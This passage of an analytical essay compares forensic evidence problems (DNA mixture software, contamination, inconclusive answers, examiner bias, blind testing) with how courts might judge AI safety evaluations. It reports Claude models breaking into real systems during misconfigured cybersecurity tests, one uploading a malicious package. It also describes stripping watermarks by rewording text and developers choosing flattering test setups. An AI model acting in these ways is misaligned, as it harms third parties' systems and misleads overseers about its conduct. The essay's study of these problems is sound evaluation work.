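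Thompson, whom the prosecution had hired, attributed the gap to a "lattice of contestable assumptions" and wanted developers to validate the programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence. Cybergenetics, which makes the other program, replied that both programs were right but that STRmix had used only about 10 percent of the data. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), a group that includes John Buckleton, one of the creators of STRmix, replied in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* that the two programs had been given different inputs and that more similar inputs give more similar results.

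Both replies plausibly explain the gap, but the gap is still a problem. If an analyst's choice of program and inputs can change the answer by a factor of 50,000, an honest analyst has to report the effect of that choice. A jury would not normally hear about it, because each side calls the expert whose figure it prefers.

### *Gissantaner* and the average error rate

The leading federal ruling on this software went the other way from *Hillary*. Police found a gun in a chest in the home of Daniel Gissantaner, who was not allowed to own one. The gun carried DNA from three people, and the laboratory linked Gissantaner to the one who had left about 7 percent of it. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of his having contributed. The trial judge excluded the result, but in 2021 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed, finding that STRmix met every part of the Daubert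 standard.

The court relied for the error rate on a study that compared mixtures with about 300,000 people known not to be in them. STRmix excluded 99.1 percent, and most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios. This is good evidence that the program rarely produces a figure like 49 million for the wrong person. But the exclusion rate is an average over many samples, and the defence was worried about one kind, a three-person mixture in which the suspect had left very little DNA. The appeals court thought a jury could weigh such doubts after cross-examination.

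The final NIST review, published three years later, supports the defence on this point. Butler and colleagues write that nobody should apply a general statement about reliability to a particular case, because samples vary in too many ways. The assessor needs test results from known samples about as complex as the one in dispute. A lawyer facing an AI evaluation should likewise ask for test results on cases similar to the one in dispute. A low failure rate across all medical questions may hide a high one for long conversations about several medicines, just as a 1 percent average can hide a higher error rate for tiny traces.

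### What public data can establish

The 2021 draft of the NIST review found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable mixture interpretation was. NIST revised that passage in the final version of December 2024, which still finds that public validation data lack the necessary detail. The final version also raises a more basic problem, that even complete data could not show a particular likelihood ratio to be accurate, because no sample has a true likelihood ratio to compare it with.

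Researchers can still test a program on public data from mixtures made with known people's DNA. They can count how often it supports including someone who is not in the mixture, and check whether its ratios fall towards 1 as the amount of DNA shrinks, as they should. They can also check calibration, which is whether evidence given a ratio of 1,000 turns up about 1,000 times as often for contributors as for others. This is practical for modest ratios, but checking a ratio of a billion directly would take more than a billion comparisons with people who did not contribute.

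Laboratories test themselves, but few publish the results. Some invited the NIST reviewers to look at their data in private. The reviewers declined because the public would have to trust NIST instead of the laboratory. The review also found that proficiency tests, which check individual analysts, mainly used samples from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. When one provider gave participants a four-person mixture with missing alleles, their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to 10²⁸, and seven wrongly excluded a contributor.

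### Answers that are neither right nor wrong

The 69 percent error rate in MIX13 is based on all 108 laboratories. Leaving out the 27 that gave no definite answer raises it to 91 percent (74 of 81). Firearms examiners have argued for years over whether to leave out such answers.

The study that satisfied PCAST, by David Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa (2014), gave 218 examiners cartridge cases fired from known guns. In 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns, examiners wrongly declared a match 22 times, correctly excluded a match 1,421 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. Those numbers support three error rates:

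| How to treat "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| As an acceptable answer | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave it out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| As an error | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST chose the middle row because prosecutors usually rely on definite answers. Examiners defend the first row, saying that an expert who declines to answer has accused nobody. Critics such as Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich reply that if the marks were clear enough to exclude the gun, failing to exclude it was a mistake. They also worry that examiners who know they are taking a test can avoid errors by calling the hard items inconclusive, which they might not do in casework.

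I think the first row is fair for a jury that hears of a match, provided examiners are as cautious at work as they were in the study. But an inconclusive answer in that study was evidence in the suspect's favour. Examiners gave it in only 11 of 1,090 comparisons (about 1 percent) when the cartridge cases came from the same gun, and in 34 percent when they came from different guns. It was therefore about 33 times as likely if the suspect's gun was not the source. A jury that hears only that the gun "could not be excluded" would probably count it against the suspect.

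Equivalents in AI evaluations include runs that crash or reach a time limit, questions the model refuses to answer, and replies for which the scorer returns no verdict. Suppose the developer in the worked case began 340 conversations and reported on the 300 that finished normally. If the other 40 were harmless software faults, leaving them out changes nothing. If all 40 contained unsafe replies that the scorer could not process, the failure rate was nearly 12 percent. The injured man's lawyer should ask for the number of runs started and the logs of every run that the report left out.

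Testers should decide how to score refusals before they see the results, and also report the score under the alternative rule. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that refuses to answer may look incapable even if it could have answered. A safety test usually counts a refusal as a success, but a patient who asks whether two medicines are dangerous together and gets no answer may come to harm.

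### Watermarks and error rates

A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI system puts into its text so that a detector can recognise the text later. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, assessed three kinds of watermark against the five Daubert factors, and none met more than two. They generated 30 texts with each method. Before any attempt to remove the watermarks, the detectors missed 70 percent of the KGW texts, 83 percent of the Unigram texts and 80 percent of the texts watermarked with an open-source version of Google's SynthID-Text.

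They then had a small AI model reword the texts while keeping the meaning. The KGW and Unigram detectors detected none of the reworded versions of texts they had detected before, and SynthID detected only one in 59.

The SynthID detector can answer "uncertain", and it did so for 80 percent of the watermarked texts. These appear to be the same 24 texts that the researchers counted as missed. If uncertain answers count as misses, the detector failed on four texts in five. A company that left them out could say the detector was right about all six watermarked texts for which it gave a definite answer. Both statements would be accurate, and a judge should insist on hearing them together.

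A likelihood ratio describes a detector more fairly than a pass or fail verdict. The KGW detector flagged none of 237 reworded human texts, and the researchers put the highest plausible false alarm rate at 1.6 percent. It flagged 30 percent of watermarked texts. A positive result is therefore useful evidence, since it is at least 19 times more probable for a watermarked text than for a human one. A negative result is nearly useless, because the detector misses most watermarked texts. For SynthID, which flagged 5.4 percent of the human texts, the ratio for a positive result is only about 4.

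The study has its own counting problems. It reports 100 successful removals of the KGW watermark, but the detector had recognised only 9 of the original 30 texts, so all 100 must be rewordings of those 9. If all the versions of one text behave alike, the result supports a removal rate above roughly 72 percent, while 100 independent successes would support 97 percent. The paper also mentions up to 450 rewording attempts for each method, of which 304 were valid for KGW, yet it gives the share of valid attempts as 34 percent. These figures are inconsistent unless the researchers counted attempts in two ways.

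### How the test setup moves a score

Tamim and Khan's figures are far worse than those of an earlier study they cite. Detectors recognised 99.8 percent of unaltered SynthID texts in the earlier study, but only 20 percent in Tamim and Khan's. Both studies tested a method called SynthID, but with different models, texts and detector settings. In the earlier study, the detection rate for KGW after the same attack was 86 percent with one language model and 33 percent with another.

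Scores for AI abilities can change in the same way. Suppose a model solves every item on a reasoning benchmark when testers adapt the setup to it, but only 70 percent with the standard setup. Both scores would be accurate, so a developer could truthfully advertise the perfect one.

The number of attempts can have as large an effect. A model that solves a problem one time in five has about a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries. A developer may report the best of several tries to advertise a skill, or a single try to show that a dangerous skill is missing, even though users can try many times.

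The right test setup depends on the question. If the question is whether a model could help someone do harm, the most capable setup is the relevant one, because a determined person will look for it. For the injured man, it is the setup in the product he used, including its hidden instructions, its memory of earlier chats and any filters that checked its replies. A developer that tested the bare model may have overstated the failures, since the product's filters might have caught some, or understated them, since the product's memory might have caused others. The simplest remedy is to run the same questions on both the bare model and the product and report the gap.

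### What 300 clean conversations can support

The developer found no failures in 300 short conversations. This puts the failure rate in such conversations below about 1 percent only if the conversations were independent and the scorer made no mistakes. The 1 percent figure is the upper 95 percent confidence limit, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials when there are no failures.

A clean sheet is less special than it looks. One unsafe reply in 300 would have raised the limit only to about 1.6 percent.

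The limit depends on the answers being independent. Suppose the developer's staff wrote 30 questions and had software reword each of them ten times. A model that knows the right dose of a medicine will probably give it however the question is worded, and a model that has it wrong may be wrong all ten times. If the ten answers to each question always matched, the test would contain only 30 separate pieces of information and the limit would rise to 9.5 percent.

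The test will usually be equivalent to somewhere between 30 and 300 independent conversations. Statisticians measure how alike the results within a group are on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten versions of each question, the test gives roughly as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × that measure) independent conversations. The last column applies the limit to a million conversations of the kind the staff tested.

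| Likeness within a group | Independent conversations | 95% limit on failure rate | Failures per million, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 19,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 53,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

The developer cannot use its own clean result to choose a row, because a test with no failures cannot show whether failures come in groups. It would have to run the same questions on a weaker model that does fail, and see whether the failures are concentrated on a few questions or spread across many. Until then, the man's lawyer can fairly use the last row, though the developer's expert can fairly call it the worst case.

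A likelihood ratio shows how much the independence of the conversations matters to the dispute. Suppose the developer says that one short conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, and the man's expert says one in 100. If the 300 conversations were independent, a result with no failures is 15 times more probable on the developer's figure, which is some evidence for it. If they amount to only 30 independent conversations, the result is 1.3 times more probable, and the report hardly helps the court choose between the two figures.

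Running the same questions again would not solve the problem. Tamim and Khan repeated their experiments with the same random settings and got byte-for-byte identical output. They rightly treated this as proof that others could reproduce the work and did not count the reruns as extra samples. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent conversations without a failure. Even at that rate, a million conversations could include up to 100 with unsafe advice.

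## Ruling out contamination and keeping a usable record

Even 300 independent, correctly scored conversations prove little if the model learned the questions and their answers in training. Forensic scientists face the same problem with contamination, when DNA gets into a sample by accident during or after collection. An analyst can then correctly match the profile to someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

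### How DNA reaches a sample by accident

Laboratories can now produce a DNA profile from a few skin cells, too few to see. People leave such traces on things they touch, and other people and objects carry them further, a process called secondary transfer. Butler and colleagues' NIST review of DNA mixtures and transfer describes a study in which people shook hands before one of them used a knife. The other person's DNA was detectable on the handle for at least a week. In another experiment, researchers found the DNA of one volunteer's child on ammunition that volunteers had handled, although the child had had no chance to touch it.

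Those innocent transfers can happen before any crime, and police, doctors and laboratory staff can add DNA afterwards. Experiments have shown that gloves, scissors, fingerprint brushes and the outside of an evidence bag can carry DNA from one item to another. New equipment may also arrive with DNA already on it, and irradiating swabs does not reliably destroy it. Between 1993 and 2009, DNA linked one unknown woman to several serious crimes in Germany and Austria. She turned out to be a worker involved in making the swabs, as Smith (2011) recounts in *Should efforts to minimise DNA contamination of forensic swabs be standardised*.

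Laboratories find some of these accidents by comparing crime samples with the profiles of people who handle evidence. Austrian researchers found 347 incidents among about 46,000 trace samples, or 0.75 percent. Switzerland had about 11.5 incidents for every 1,000 profiles sent to its national database. Police officers were the source of 86 percent of the Swiss incidents and genetics laboratories of 11 percent. A Norwegian study found 16 cases of police contamination that nobody had noticed, and in six of them the officer reported taking no part in the investigation.

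These figures are minimums, because the comparison detects contamination only from people whose profiles are on the staff list. If stray DNA comes from a suspect in another case, analysts see an ordinary match.

A likelihood ratio cannot expose the mistake because it concerns whose DNA is in the sample, not how or when it got there. *Current state*, a review of how to assess DNA results when transfer is possible, finds little debate about whether scientists should help courts decide whose DNA it is, but less clarity about whether they should help decide how or when it got there. *Indirect DNA Transfer and Forensic Implications*, another review, adds that indirect transfer makes an item more likely to yield a mixture, the kind of sample on which laboratories disagree most.

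### Adam Scott and the re-used tray

In October 2011 police charged Adam Scott with raping a woman in Manchester. The only evidence was a partial DNA profile from one of six swabs. The profile matched his at 17 of 20 alleles, and the laboratory, LGC Forensics, put the chance of such a match with an unrelated person at about one in a billion. Scott denied having been in Manchester and spent more than four months in custody.

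In *Report into the circumstances of a complaint* (2012), Andrew Rennison, then the government's forensic science regulator, traced the DNA to a spitting incident in Exeter. LGC had put Scott's saliva through a DNA-extraction robot, which mixed each sample in one cell of a disposable plastic tray. A technician should have thrown away the used trays but reloaded some as if they were new. Days later, the robot put the rape sample into the cell that had held Scott's saliva.

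LGC missed two warnings. Each batch included a blank, a sample that should contain no DNA, and the blank in the rape batch gave a strong profile. The scientist on the case was told that a single dirty tube or pipette was the likely cause. On 11 October, staff discovered that someone had re-used trays in another batch. They changed the procedure but did not check far enough back.

Scott's phone was in Plymouth a few hours after the rape, which raised the doubt that cleared him. The detective in charge pressed for more tests. The first one confirmed the match because the laboratory had retested the same contaminated extract. His profile stopped appearing only when staff tested the original swabs.

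The robot's records then established the cause of the contamination. Scott's saliva and the rape sample had occupied the same cell position, and the blank contained traces of another sample from the saliva batch. But the technicians had kept no record of who loaded the trays, so nobody could find out who made the mistake. The Forensic Science Regulator later corrected two dates in the report, one of which had put the rape a year too early, and published the corrections beside it. AI developers should likewise publish corrections to a system card beside the original.

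### Farah Jama and the unread file

In July 2006 staff at a Melbourne nightclub found a 48-year-old woman unconscious in a locked toilet cubicle. She feared that someone had spiked her drink and assaulted her. One of four swabs carried a single intact sperm and 15 fragments. The DNA profile matched Farah Jama, a Somali-born school student who said he had never been to the club. No witness or camera placed him there. According to *DNA in the dock* (2018), a reprint of a 2009 newspaper article, a forensic scientist put the chance that the DNA was someone else's at one in 800 billion. Szego's *wrongfully accused* reports that the jury took half an hour to convict him.

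Before the trial, a detective who knew that another woman had made a complaint about Jama a day earlier, later withdrawn, asked whether one sample could have contaminated the other. The police laboratory replied that different people had examined the samples at different times and in different areas. That ruled out an accident in the laboratory, but not one at the hospital. Porter (2012), in *The Crime That Never Happened*, explains that the same doctor had examined both women in the same room, about a day apart. The first woman had Jama's dried semen in her hair, and a flake probably fell into an open box of slides.

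The file on the first complaint named the doctor and the place, but neither side had read it before the trial. Jama's new lawyer asked for it, and the police refused. Prosecutors studied it while preparing to oppose bail, and in December 2009 they told the appeal court that contamination was likely. Jama had served 16 months. Frank Vincent, the retired judge who investigated, wrote that the DNA evidence seemed to have "an almost mystical infallibility". He believed the account of the flake, although nobody could prove it. The evidence for it was the shared room and doctor. An independent expert had also failed to reproduce the laboratory's result.

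### The knife in Perugia

In the Perugia murder case, the experts never identified how any accidental contamination had happened. Meredith Kercher, a British student, was killed there in November 2007. Prosecutors said that a kitchen knife from Raffaele Sollecito's flat had Kercher's DNA on the blade and his girlfriend Amanda Knox's on the handle, and that Sollecito's DNA was on the clasp of Kercher's bra. A court convicted Knox and Sollecito in 2009. On appeal, the judges appointed two independent experts, Stefano Conti and Carla Vecchiotti, who reported in 2011.

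*DNA and the law in Italy*, which Vecchiotti co-wrote, summarises their findings on the knife. The blade sample tested negative for blood and for human material. It held too little DNA for the instrument to measure, and the peaks on the sample's chart were far below the usual threshold. The police laboratory had not repeated the analysis or followed the recommended precautions for such tiny samples. Police had left the clasp on the floor for 46 days before collecting it, and their own video recorded officers handling it with gloves that looked dirty.

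The appeal court acquitted Knox and Sollecito in October 2011. Italy's highest court annulled that verdict in 2013, another court convicted them again in 2014, and the highest court finally cleared them in March 2015. One unrepeated reading near zero cannot distinguish a real trace of Kercher's DNA on the knife from a stray one. Prosecutors had a serious argument that nobody had shown how her DNA could have reached the knife by accident, but the laboratory had skipped the repeat test that might have answered the experts.

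Courts differ on how much weight they give to possible contamination. In England, Terence and David Reed lost an appeal in which they argued that their DNA had contaminated pieces of a knife handle. According to Smith, the court thought the other evidence sufficient. NSW Courts' *DNA Evidence Ruled Inadmissible as “Investigator Mediated Contamination” Was Possible* reports that a judge in a circumstantial firearms case in Western Australia excluded the DNA evidence because investigators might have transferred the DNA. Roebuck Forensics' *Investigator-Mediated Contamination* calls this the first published Australian exclusion on that ground, though Roebuck's expert worked for the defence. A lawyer who alleges contamination should say how it could have happened, and the side relying on the result should have records that can rule it out.

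### The missing data in Colorado

Records help only if nobody edits them. Yvonne Woods worked as a DNA analyst at Colorado's state crime laboratory for 29 years. In 2023 an intern on a research project noticed that data were missing from one of her old cases. State investigators concluded that she had deleted or altered data in ways that hid problems with her control samples, and had left some tests out of her case files. They identified more than a thousand affected cases but did not find that she had invented matches. In January 2025 prosecutors charged her with 102 felonies, including forgery and perjury.

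Deleting a failed control is especially harmful. In Scott's case, the blank was the first sign in the laboratory's own data that something had gone wrong with the batch containing the rape samples.

### Why a mistake limits the force of a match

An innocent person can match a crime sample by coincidence or by mistake. Call the probability of a coincidental match *c* and the probability that the laboratory reports a match by mistake *m*. If analysts always report a true match, the likelihood ratio is:

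1 ÷ (*c* + *m* × (1 − *c*))

When *c* is one in a billion and *m* is one in a thousand, the sum in brackets is almost exactly one in a thousand, so the match is worth about 1,000 to one, and making the coincidence rarer would barely change that.

| Chance of coincidence | Chance of a mistaken match | Value of the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | None | 1 billion to one |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 26,000 | About 26,000 to one |
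| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 to one |
| 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 to one |

The second row comes from LGC's own check after the Scott case, which compared the results of about 26,000 samples from the robots and found no other contamination. One in 26,000 is probably too low an estimate, because many of those samples could not have produced a match with a suspect.

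The difference matters most when DNA is the only evidence, as it was against Jama. Suppose a million men were equally likely to have been the source. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 to one would raise the matching man's chance of being the source to about one in a thousand, while 800 billion to one would make it almost certain that he was.

The chance that stray DNA wrongly implicates a particular person depends on where the samples have been. A prosecutor could fairly object that one in a thousand is too high for any particular person, since the stray DNA has to be that person's, and the chance might be tiny for a man whose DNA had never been near the sample. But Scott's saliva had gone through the same machine two days before processing of the rape samples began, and the doctor had examined Jama's partner in the same room. An expert who says the chance is zero, as a police scientist did at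 Jama's trial, should have records to prove it.

The same limit applies to AI evaluations. Suppose one evaluation in fifty has a hidden fault that would make any model look safe. Even a clean result from a million conversations could then favour the developer's account by no more than about 50 to one. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often such faults occur.

### Test leakage

Test leakage means that test items or their answers reach a model during training. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are published online with their answers. A developer can also leak its own private test by training a model on the questions it failed. If the developer then reruns those questions, the score will improve even if the model still fails similar ones.

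The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that uses automatic tests to check a model's bug fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, said the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier. Leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory, which inflates scores. OpenAI also audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent of those had tests that rejected working solutions, which lowers scores. A court cannot assume that the two faults cancel out.

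Testers have several ways to look for leakage:

- They can search the training data for the test items. Only the developer can usually do this, and the search may miss rewordings. In 2023, researchers trained a small model on reworded benchmark questions until its scores rivalled those of GPT-4, then the leading model, and a standard search for overlapping text did not detect the leak.
- They can check whether the model knows something it could hardly know otherwise. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, published in 2025, Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models a description of a bug without the code and asked which file contained it. The models were right up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified problems, but at most 53 percent on problems from other projects. Part of that gap may arise because the benchmark uses famous projects whose code is all over the internet.
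- They can measure how strongly the model predicts the exact wording of a question. A 2024 study found that most methods of this kind barely did better than guessing on large language models.
- They can compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones. The MathArena project, described in a 2025 paper, tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as they take place. Its researchers found strong signs that questions from a 2024 competition had leaked.

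New questions are the best check for a court, since an outsider can write them without seeing the training data. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones, or the score may drop only because they are harder. The other methods work better for proving leakage than for ruling it out. A model that recites an answer word for word has almost certainly seen it, but models can also learn from answers they cannot recite.

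Leakage also raises a problem like the one DNA experts face when they try to work out how DNA got where it was found. A score shows that the model gave the right answer, but not how it arrived at it. For some purposes that hardly matters, since a patient who asks a leaked question and gets a safe answer is no worse off. It matters when a lawyer uses the score to predict how the model will answer untested questions.

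### Misconfigured test environments

Contamination can also happen during the test itself. In September 2025, researchers reported that some SWE-bench tasks gave models access to the software's later history, where they could look up the real fix. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had come across leaked answers to nine of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a web research test, while searching the web as the test requires. If staff do not clear a chatbot's memory between test conversations, an answer in one can affect the next, a fault closer to LGC's re-used trays.

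A test can also reach the outside world by accident. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

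Anyone relying on the written test plan would have misdescribed these tests in court. The result is also harder to interpret, because a developer could argue that a model told it is in a simulation behaves differently than it would with real targets. An opponent could cite Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Settling the argument requires the full transcripts, and preferably a rerun in a properly sealed environment where testers change only what they tell the model about its targets.

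### What a later examiner needs

Scott's case turned on logs that a robot kept automatically, and Jama's on a file that somebody had kept but nobody had read. An AI evaluation produces its records on a computer, so keeping them costs very little. A later examiner needs:

- The exact model version, meaning an identifier for the stored copy that the staff tested. A product name is not enough, because a company can change the model behind it.
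- Every prompt, including the hidden instructions that come before the user's first message. The file should also record who wrote each question, when, and whether anyone had published it before the model's training ended.
- The settings, such as the degree of randomness, the length limits, the tools available, and whether memory and internet access were on. The network log should be there too, since the staff may be wrong about the last of these.
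- The full transcripts, with times and any use of tools. A table of scores would not have revealed what the models did in Anthropic's tests.
- The discarded runs and the reason for discarding each one. This includes earlier runs of the same questions, even if staff later improved the model.
- The scorer, whether a person or a model, with the scoring instructions, the original marks and any later changes to them. If the scorer was a model, its exact version matters as well.

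Staff should never overwrite an original file. They can compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and give the codes to an outsider on the day of the test. This would expose later editing of the kind alleged against Woods, though it wouldn't prove that the test was sound or that the files are complete.

At the time of the Scott case, no rule required the technicians to record who handled the trays. Few rules yet say what an AI developer must keep from a routine evaluation. Once a company expects a lawsuit, however, US federal courts can penalise it for failing to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. The injured man's lawyer should therefore write to the developer at once, asking it to keep these records and the model version itself, though getting the developer to hand them over is a separate matter.

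### Sixty leaked questions

Suppose the records show that staff took 60 of the 300 questions from a set published with model answers before the chatbot's training ended. Those 60 are weak evidence about how the chatbot handles unfamiliar questions. The other 240 conversations contain no failures, and counting only those raises the 95 percent limit on the failure rate from about 1 percent to about 1.2 percent.

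That change alone will not win the case. The limit rises much further if the 300 conversations were 30 questions, each reworded ten times. If the leaked items were all the versions of six questions, only 24 separate questions would remain, and the limit could reach nearly 12 percent.

The developer should replace the leaked questions with 60 new ones written by independent doctors, but passing all of them would not prove that leakage had made no difference. A model that fails one time in a hundred would pass 60 independent questions in a row about 55 percent of the time.

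The man's lawyer should ask for the results of the first run of the 300 questions as well as those in the report. If the chatbot failed nine questions in the first run and staff trained it on those nine before rerunning the test, the clean result is weak evidence of how it would answer similar questions.

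## Keeping the tester independent and the test blind

Complete records let an outsider see how staff marked each reply, but not whether they would have marked it differently without knowing which result the company wanted. Researchers have tried to measure how such knowledge affects working forensic experts.

### Two experiments on expert judgement

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) examines a DNA mixture from a real gang-rape case in Georgia. One attacker had made a plea bargain and named other men, who denied taking part. The court could not admit his testimony without corroboration. The analysts on the case provided that corroboration by concluding that one of the men could not be excluded as a contributor. An inconclusive result would probably have kept the testimony out.

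The researchers gave the same charts to 17 other analysts at one accredited government laboratory. These analysts received the technical details they needed, such as the amount of DNA, but heard nothing about the plea bargain. Only one agreed that the man could not be excluded, four called the result inconclusive, and 12 excluded him.

The split among the 17 is good evidence that reading a mixture involves personal judgement. The evidence of bias is weaker, because the study had no comparison group of analysts who heard about the plea bargain. The original analysts may have followed different guidelines or held a minority view. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework, and expect outside information to matter most when the evidence is ambiguous.

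Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues later made the missing comparison in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were. All of the experts read the same files, but some were led to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts a typical prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defence experts.

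The experts scored four offenders on two scales, and the gap was much wider on the more subjective one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts were judging people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to laboratory work. The effect could be larger in real cases than in the experiment, because lawyers choose experts they expect to agree with them.

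In the worked case, marking a reply as safe or unsafe is also a subjective judgement, at least for borderline replies. If the developer's staff did the marking, they knew whose chatbot they were marking. That doesn't prove any mark is wrong, and a judge has no formula for discounting the report, but it is another reason to have a clinician mark the replies again. The injured man's expert is open to the same objection, because the injured man is paying for the opinion. The fairest arrangement would be for doctors to mark a shuffled set of replies from several chatbots without knowing which company's chatbot wrote each reply or which side was paying.

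### The fingerprint that four experts got wrong

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database of millions of prints, and the computer returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

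On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reached a negative result. Two days later, and a week before meeting the Spanish examiners to discuss the result, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed independent expert also concluded that the print was his. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised to him.

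The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, published its investigation of the error in 2006. The two men's prints were unusually similar, with about ten matching points. But after finding those points, the examiners began to see further details in the blurred print from Madrid because they had seen them in Mayfield's clear one, which the investigators called circular reasoning.

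The second FBI examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and some members of an international panel thought this had tainted the check. The inspector general found no compelling evidence that it had, partly because the court's expert, who did not work with the first examiner, made the same mistake. That is a reasonable argument against blaming office pressure. But the court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the expected answer, and the review was independent of the FBI but not blind. The inspector general still recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first result.

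Mayfield's religion played a part only after the match, because the examiners did not know he was Muslim when they made it. By the time the Spanish result arrived, they had learned this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have re-examined the match with more scepticism if it had been to someone without that background.

The developer may report that a second member of staff checked the marks. The man's lawyer should ask whether that person could see the first marks. If so, the second opinion adds little. A consultant hired by the developer to read the finished report is in much the same position as the expert in Mayfield's case.

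### Giving examiners information in stages

DNA specialists, including Dan Krane of Wright State University, proposed a remedy in 2008 called sequential unmasking. As Krane describes it, analysts should reach and record their conclusions about the evidence sample before they look at the suspect's profile. The inspector general made a similar recommendation for fingerprints. If the FBI examiners had first listed the details they could see in the Madrid print, anyone could have seen which ones they added after looking at Mayfield's.

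Some information is both useful and biasing. A pathologist may need to know where police found a body, but the location may also suggest who is guilty. Dror and Hampikian dealt with this by giving the 17 analysts the laboratory details and withholding the story of the case. A doctor judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe often needs to see the earlier messages, but doesn't need to know the product's name or whether the company has already fixed the problem.

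A developer could apply the same method to scoring:

1. Staff write down what counts as unsafe, with examples, before they run the test.
2. Two doctors mark each reply separately, without knowing which model produced it.
3. The doctors see each other's marks, and any marks from an AI scorer, only after both have finished.
4. If a doctor then changes a mark, the record keeps the original and the reason for the change.

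If the developer in the worked case defined "unsafe" only after reading the replies, a clean score is weak evidence, because staff could have chosen a definition that excluded even the worst reply.

### Testing a laboratory without telling it

Accredited crime laboratories in the United States must test their analysts regularly, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Houston in the Blind* (Olson, 2018) points to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know they are being observed. An analyst may take more care over a test sample than over a routine blood sample.

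In September 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public crime laboratory independent of the police, began slipping invented cases into its toxicology work. By December it had extended the programme to firearms and drugs, and had introduced blind verification in firearms (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). A year later it added DNA and fingerprints (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Quality staff, who know the right answers, make the samples and submit them as ordinary evidence. For blood alcohol, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes 317 such cases between 2015 and 2018, 89 with no alcohol and 228 with one of five known concentrations.

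Across all its disciplines, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 and finished work on 901. Analysts recognised only 51 of them as tests. In firearms, examiners made 570 comparisons in 51 blind cases up to June 2021 and gave no wrong answers, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40 percent of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. If errors tend to occur together within a case, the sample is closer to 51 cases than to 570 comparisons, and 51 cases without an error put the upper limit on the share of cases with errors at about 6 percent.

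*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that programmes like this can supply the error rates that courts have lacked. The main objections are practical. Houston aimed for blind samples equal to 5 percent of its monthly caseload, which is a burden for a laboratory with a backlog. Someone has to make convincing fake evidence and paperwork. In a small laboratory where examiners telephone detectives about their cases, a single call could expose the test. Low error rates also take many tests to confirm. Showing that a laboratory errs in fewer than one case in a thousand would take about 3,000 blind cases without a mistake.

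These costs mostly disappear when testing the scorer of an AI evaluation. Someone outside the scoring team could mix 30 replies that doctors have already judged unsafe into the developer's 300. If the scorer catches all 30, it probably misses fewer than about 10 percent of unsafe replies. With a 10 percent miss rate, a model that gives an unsafe reply one time in a hundred would still have only about a 7 percent chance of a clean result, compared with 5 percent under a perfect scorer. If the scorer catches only 15, a clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The planted replies must be as subtle as real mistakes, such as a correct dose for a patient whose other medicine makes it dangerous. If the developer has never run this check, the man's lawyer can ask for one using the stored transcripts.

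### Who runs AI evaluations, and under what pressure

Developers run and publish most safety evaluations of their own products, as Kaur noted, and a bad result can delay a release. Staff may also own shares in the company, and the people who wrote the test may report to managers who want to launch. Outside evaluators have fewer of these ties, but they often need the developer's permission to test a model and may hope for more work from the same company.

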